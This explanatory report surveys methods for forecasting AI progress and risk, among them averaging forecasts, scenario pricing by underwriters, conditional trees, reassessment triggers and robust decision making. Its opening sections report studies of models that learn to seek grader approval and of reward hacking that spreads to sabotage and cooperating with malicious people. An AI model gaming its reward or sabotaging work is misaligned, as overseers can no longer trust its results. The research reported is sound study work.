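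The most important prediction from this work so far is that varied training, which developers use to make models more capable, could also produce models that care about pleasing the grader. *Physics of RL* sets out the idea with a toy mathematical model, and Apollo's framework leads to the same expectation. Suppose each round of training doubles the frequency of any strategy that earned a reward, and a trick that works on only one kind of task starts out 100 times as common as the general strategy of working out what the grader wants. If all 20 rounds use the same kind of task, both strategies double every time and the trick stays 100 times as common. If there are two kinds of task with ten rounds each, the trick doubles ten times and the general strategy twenty times, so the general strategy gains a factor of 1,024 on the trick and ends up about ten times as common.

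Experiments have so far given this worry mixed support. In July 2026, researchers at Apollo and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run. They used invented documents to teach each version that its grader preferred one thing and that another authority, such as its users, preferred something else. Versions from later in the run tended more to follow the grader's preference. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the test on Olmo 3, an openly documented model, and did not find the effect. This was a course project on a different model, so it doesn't refute the original result, but it suggests that more reinforcement learning doesn't always make a model seek reward. Neither experiment varied the range of training tasks, so the prediction about variety still needs a direct test.

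Researchers have had similar trouble predicting whether a model that learns to cheat on its training tasks will misbehave more widely. In an Anthropic study, the model's wider misbehavior included sabotage and cooperating with malicious people. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports an attempt to reproduce this with open models, which consistently learned to cheat but showed serious misalignment in only some tests. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, which compares several such studies, adds that the reproduction's results also varied between models and between runs. A developer who catches a model cheating therefore has a reason to investigate, but can't yet calculate how likely the model is to do something worse.

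In a stricter test, researchers would publish their predictions before a training run begins, including which traits will become more common and by how much, and outsiders would then measure the finished model. Misalignment forecasters lack the kind of track record that weather forecasters have, and dozens of such predictions would produce one. Even a good record would mainly help estimate one of Carlsmith's six steps, how hard it is to build capable AI that doesn't seek power. It would help much less in estimating whether people could stop an AI that does seek power.

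## Does combining methods work better than using one?

Forecasters can combine methods by averaging several forecasts of the same quantity. Simple mathematics shows that this helps when the forecasts err in different directions. Forecasters can also chain methods that do different jobs, for example by having one group write scenarios and another estimate how likely each one is. The evidence for chaining AI forecasts is still limited, and consists mainly of a formal model, a two-day workshop and a study in which eight people rated the results.

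### When averaging helps

When two forecasts are averaged, their errors cancel only if the true number lies between them. Suppose one method forecasts 20 major AI-assisted frauds in a country next year and another forecasts 40. If the true number is 32, the forecasts are off by 12 and 8, but their average, 30, is off by only 2. If the true number is 50, the forecasts are off by 30 and 10, and the average is off by 20, which is no better than picking one of the two at random.

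With more forecasts, the benefit depends on how strongly their errors correlate. If each of *n* forecasts has a typical error of *σ*, and any two errors have a correlation of *ρ*, the typical error of the average is

*σ* × √(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*)

The table applies this to forecasts that are each typically off by 10 points.

| Correlation between errors | Average of 4 forecasts | Average of 16 | Average of an unlimited number |
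|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 7.9 | 7.3 | 7.1 |
| 0.9 | 9.6 | 9.5 | 9.5 |

Averaging two independent forecasts gives a typical error of 7.1, the same as averaging an unlimited number of forecasts whose errors have a correlation of 0.5. Adding a second method with different weaknesses can therefore reduce error more than adding another hundred experts who think like the first hundred.

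AI forecasts probably share many of their errors. Sarma and colleagues note that forecasters and AI companies have overlapping social networks and incentives, and that the field relies heavily on a few models based on computing power. Expert surveys, prediction markets and those models have all moved towards earlier dates for AGI, which could mean either that separate evidence supports earlier dates or that everyone is relying on the same data. When experts, superforecasters and the public all underestimated AI progress, averaging their forecasts could not have corrected the error. Giving more weight to people with good records helps on short-term questions, but nobody yet knows how to set those weights for forecasts that reach decades ahead.

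The choice of average also matters when people disagree about small probabilities. At the end of the Forecasting Research Institute's collaboration on AI risk, the median sceptic gave existential catastrophe a 0.12% chance and the median concerned participant gave it 20%. The plain average of these is about 10%, while the geometric mean of the odds, which many forecasters prefer, gives about 1.7%. Publishing either number alone would hide the disagreement that a government most needs to know about.

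### Writing the disaster first, then pricing it

Chaining methods lets one supply what another lacks. For example, scenario writers can describe dangers that nobody has listed, and people who are good at estimating probabilities can then judge how likely they are. But mistakes in one step carry into the next rather than cancelling out.

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose to do this with insurance underwriters, the specialists who price risks.

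1. An agency writes a detailed story of one AI catastrophe, including decisions that could have prevented it.
2. Underwriters estimate how often such an event would happen and how much it would cost.
3. Meanwhile, they update their estimates for kinds of disaster that have already happened.
4. The agency combines the estimates into a total expected loss.
5. It publishes the story and the numbers, then starts on another story.

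American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. A federal programme requires them to estimate their losses from invented attacks, such as a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta. The scenario specifies the street corner, the time and the wind direction. But insurers mainly report losses, not probabilities, so the programme is a precedent for only half of the underwriters' task.

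If a disaster would happen once in 200 years and cost $40 billion, the expected loss is $200 million a year. If an analyst who studies only past events has a 25% chance of thinking of it anyway, their estimate of the total expected loss will be, on average, $150 million a year too low.

Carpenter and colleagues want the writers and underwriters to work separately. Someone who has spent weeks inventing a catastrophe may come to find it likely, and underwriters can read the story more sceptically. This is sensible, but vivid detail can mislead readers too. The losses are easier to estimate when the story is precise, but an attack at that exact place and time has almost no chance of happening. The underwriters therefore have to estimate the frequency of all similar attacks, and they may disagree about which attacks count as similar.

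The proposal's mathematical model favours speculation partly because it assumes that underwriters' errors in estimating losses average zero, so each new story tends to bring the total closer to the truth. If underwriters consistently overestimate imagined disasters, each new story makes the total less accurate. Carpenter and colleagues expect such false alarms mostly in the early rounds. They haven't run a trial, and they say that trying the process is the best way to find out whether it is useful. They also suggest keeping some stories private, because attackers could learn from them and a misaligned AI might favour harms that nobody had imagined.

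In 2023, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, ran a workshop that used a looser version of this chain. The organisers wrote four scenarios for 2030 that differed in how fast AI advanced, how many developers were in the lead and how far they cooperated. Experts named developments that would make each scenario more likely and ranked them. The group then matched the top twenty or so with possible government policies or agreements between companies, and turned them into forecasting questions. Mixed teams of AI experts and professional forecasters then estimated the probabilities.

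One question was whether more than ten developers would be at the forefront of AI in 2030. The median forecast was 51% or 68%, depending on policy towards AI hardware. An official could use this comparison, but each question had only five or six respondents on average, and Metaculus warned that the forecasts had "low to moderate resilience".

The scenarios also aged quickly. In a story that participants wrote for one of them, terrorists use AI to blackmail politicians on a huge scale in 2026, and governments respond by agreeing to pause AI development. China is at least five years behind in the story. But in November 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said the American lead was rarely more than six to 12 months, as StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Any probability estimated for the world of that story would now need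 to be re-estimated.

### Turning a distant risk into nearer questions

A conditional tree links a forecast about a distant date, such as 2100, to events people can observe sooner, and records how much each event would change the forecast. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) tested this method at the Forecasting Research Institute.

The researchers interviewed 21 experts, mostly on AI risk, and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They then named events, often for 2030, 2050 and 2070, that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would change that estimate substantially. A team of question writers turned the answers into 75 questions with resolution criteria. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute rating each question, and the researchers used these ratings to help choose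 a smaller set for careful study. They compared 13 of the interview questions with ten popular AI questions from forecasting platforms.

The score for each question was the share of a forecaster's uncertainty about extinction that the answer should remove:

(*H*(before) − expected *H*(after)) / *H*(before)

Here *H* measures the uncertainty in a probability *p* and equals −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*). A question scores well if its answer could change the forecast a lot and both answers are reasonably likely. A question about a dramatic event with almost no chance of happening usually scores badly.

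The table gives average scores from the superforecasters and from a separate group of 11 experts who were worried about AI.

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030, do AI systems stop many people from voting, travelling or using their money? | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| By 2050, does AI kill over a million people, with an ineffective response? | 6.3% | Not asked |
| By 2050, do developers have to shut down an expensive AI that seeks power? | 1.6% | 3.0% |
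| By 2070, is there still no AGI that experts consider aligned? | 0.4% | 14.7% |
| Will AI pass a demanding conversation test by 2029? (popular question) | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews scored nine times as high on average as the popular ones. If there were no real difference, a gap this large would appear about 2.5% of the time. For questions that resolve later, the ratio was eleven, but there were so few raters that this result could easily be chance.

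The interview questions for 2030 were nine times as informative as the popular ones, but the average one would still remove only about 1.2% of a superforecaster's uncertainty, compared with about 0.1% for a popular question. The popular questions were also an easy standard to beat, because people had mostly written them for their own interest, not as signs of extinction.

One superforecaster strongly affected the result. This person gave the 2030 event about voting, travel and money a 0.5% chance, but would raise their estimate of extinction risk from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. That produced a score of 25%. The other seven thought the event was much more likely and would hardly change their extinction forecasts if it happened. Without this forecaster, the question's average score would have been about 0.5%, and the ninefold advantage would have been roughly sixfold.

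Another problem is that the scores measure how far people *expect* to change their minds. The 2025 biosecurity study raised doubts about such expectations. McCaslin and colleagues say nobody knows how accurate conditional forecasts are. Their participants often began with impossible answers, rating extinction together with another event as more likely than extinction alone. When the first questions resolve in 2030, the researchers could ask the same people again to see whether they update as they predicted.

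### Deciding in advance what would change the plan

An informative question helps a government only if somebody acts on the answer. Sarma and colleagues recommend reassessment triggers, which are observable events after which planners must reconsider a policy. They suggest two such events: the automation of more than half of AI research, and AI systems becoming able to complete software projects of several weeks by themselves. Either event would undermine plans that assume slow progress.

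Different policies need different triggers. Sarma and colleagues would base security measures on what AI can do in tests before its release, because acting only once it is widely used could be too late. Governments can base help for displaced workers on job losses and wages, but they need years to build the unemployment insurance and retraining programmes to provide it.

A trigger must also leave enough time to respond. Suppose a ministry needs a year to prepare for agents that can do tasks of a certain length. The trigger should be set at about a third of that length if task time horizons double every seven months, but at about a tenth if they double every 3.6 months, as they were doing in late 2026. A trigger based on the old seven-month trend would now come several months too late.

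Sarma and colleagues advise against trip wires that set off a fixed response. AI has already passed professional exams and other thresholds that once seemed remarkable, but policy hardly changed. When AI reaches a threshold, people argue about what it means, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee.

But if officials can decide that a threshold doesn't matter, they may do nothing. A reasonable compromise is for the government to commit to a review and leave the response open. It would name the measurement, the body that takes it, the decision to reconsider and the deadline. The trigger about software projects lacks most of these details. At the current rate of progress, agents would be able to do two weeks' work on METR's tests around March 2027. They have done much worse on companies' real work, so officials could spend months arguing about whether the trigger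 had been met.

### Why a conditional forecast is not a causal one

An official choosing a policy needs to know what it will cause, which a conditional forecast doesn't necessarily show. In Alexander's example, voters may throw out a government because the economy is already bad, and the economy may stay bad under the winners. The table adds invented numbers in which the election result has no effect on the economy.

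| Before the election | Chance | Opposition wins | Economy is bad a year later, whoever wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slump | 50% | 80% | 70% |
| No slump | 50% | 40% | 20% |

The correct conditional forecast is a 53% chance of a bad economy if the opposition wins and 33% if it loses. A voter who took the gap of about 20 points as the effect of voting for the opposition would be completely wrong.

The workshop's 51% and 68% have the same ambiguity. A government might be more likely to adopt a hardware policy when few developers are in the lead anyway, in which case the 17-point gap would overstate the policy's effect. Conditional trees don't require causal links either. The lack of a causal link matters less for a warning sign. Fever, for example, is useful evidence of infection even though cooling the patient won't cure it.

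Forecasters can get closer to a causal answer by holding other conditions fixed. In the example, they would compare the two election results once assuming a slump and once assuming none, and would find no difference either time. Ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a human panel but manageable for an AI. Alexander says at least one company tries something like this, though no study shows how well it works. The method would still fail if the forecaster left out an important common cause.

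Around November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts Alexander spoke to, writing in November 2026, thought AI had since improved but was still behind the best superforecasters. To study causal forecasts, the institute is using Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*. Testers can replay a game many times from the same saved position, which they can't do with real history.

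For example, a tester could ask an AI how likely war is in Freeciv if a player signs an alliance. To check the conditional forecast, the tester would count how often war follows in ordinary replays where the player happens to sign one. To check the causal forecast, the tester would return to the saved position and compare replays in which the player is made to sign with replays in which the player can't. An AI that confuses the two forecasts in Freeciv probably can't be trusted with policy, but one that tells them apart has shown only that it can do so in a world with fixed rules.

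### What does a six-week training delay achieve?

Forecasters faced a real causal question on 30 November 2026, when Amodei revealed in an essay that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

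The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, used a model of AI progress to estimate how much the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities. The median estimate was only two to three days, which the group thinks is slightly too low (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Most progress would continue during the delay because research would continue.

The group also modelled waiting periods, during which a company may not use a newly developed model for AI research. Anthropic is trying a 14-day period, and Amodei suggests that the law should require 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the group's model to estimate how long such periods would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI).

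| Policy | What it postpones | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | 2 weeks |
| 14-day waiting period | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60–90-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60-day waiting period | Superintelligence | 126 days |

The figures for waiting periods assume that companies keep to them throughout the period of rapid progress, whereas Anthropic's delay happened once.

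These are causal forecasts, because the modellers change the policy and keep everything else the same. They are useful mainly for comparing policies. The two sets of estimates broadly agree, but they come from the same model and would share its errors. The group had also underestimated how soon AI would speed up progress. Nobody can check the estimate of two to three days, because nobody can observe what would have happened if Anthropic had started on time.

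Amodei's description is consistent with the group's estimate, because a company that waits six weeks can lose much of its lead over rivals and still barely postpone dangerous AI. Anthropic wanted the time mainly to protect the model against theft and improve its alignment. The estimate leaves out those benefits, which could matter more than a delay of a few days.

### Plans that do tolerably well in many futures

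When planners can't agree on probabilities, they can look for a plan that avoids disaster in most of the futures they can imagine. RAND researchers developed a method for this called robust decision making. Analysts simulate each plan in hundreds or thousands of futures, find the conditions in which it fails, then change it and test it again. One common measure is regret, which is how much worse a plan performs in a given future than the best plan for that future.

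In this invented example, a government chooses between three AI safety plans. The figures are total costs in billions of dollars, including any damage.

| Plan | Slow progress | Fast progress, strong defences | Fast progress, weak defences | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 10 | 100 | 70 |
| Staged safeguards | 5 | 8 | 40 | 10 |
| Strict limits now | 30 | 25 | 30 | 30 |

Staged safeguards have the lowest worst-case regret, so a cautious government might choose them without agreeing on how likely each future is. But if slow progress has a 90% chance and the other two futures have 5% each, waiting costs $5.5 billion on average and staged safeguards cost $6.9 billion. The extra $1.4 billion is like an insurance premium that may be worth paying, but the government could have spent the money on something else.

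The choice of futures also affects the answer. Suppose someone adds a catastrophe in which waiting costs $1,000 billion, staged safeguards $900 billion and strict limits $100 billion. Strict limits now have by far the lowest maximum regret, although nobody has said how likely the catastrophe is. Sarma and colleagues similarly object that planning around the worst case can justify almost any amount of precaution. They add that the harms of excessive caution are easy to miss, because nobody can count the inventions that researchers never pursued.

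One recommendation is to start with measures that would be useful whenever powerful AI arrives, such as building technical expertise in government and the ability to test AI systems. These are easy to defend, but they don't settle the hardest choices, like whether to stop a particular training run.

### Risks that make one another worse

Even accurate estimates of separate risks can give a badly wrong total if one risk causes another. Suppose two expert panels correctly estimate that a major cyberattack has a 10% chance of happening this year and would cost $10 billion, and that a national power failure has a 5% chance and would cost $20 billion. Multiplying each probability by its cost and adding the results gives an expected loss of $2 billion.

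Now suppose the power failure has a 32% chance of happening if there is a cyberattack and a 2% chance if there isn't, so its overall chance is still 5%. If both happen, repairs take much longer and the total damage is $100 billion.

| What happens | Chance | Damage | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack only | 6.8% | $10 billion | $0.68 billion |
| Power failure only | 1.8% | $20 billion | $0.36 billion |
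| Both | 3.2% | $100 billion | $3.20 billion |
| Total | | | $4.24 billion |

The true expected loss is more than twice the sum of the separate estimates, and three quarters of the true loss comes from a combination that neither panel considered.

One disaster can also trigger others of the same kind. Carpenter and colleagues note that a newly discovered way into computer systems may lead to a series of attacks, but they model attacks as unrelated. If each attack triggers 0.5 more on average, the total is twice the original number, and if each triggers 0.8 more, the total is five times the original number. A modest error in this average can therefore make the forecast badly wrong.

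AI risks could interact in similar ways. A capability jump might help criminals and leave developers less time to check a new system for misalignment, while competition might push companies to release it anyway. Jackson and colleagues say current risk models can't handle this many variables and interactions. Even the 24 risks in the largest Delphi study form 276 pairs, not counting groups of three or more.

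Scenario writers and wargame players can find the few combinations of events that seem most dangerous. Forecasters can then estimate, for example, the chance of a power failure given a cyberattack, a question that two separate panels would not have considered.
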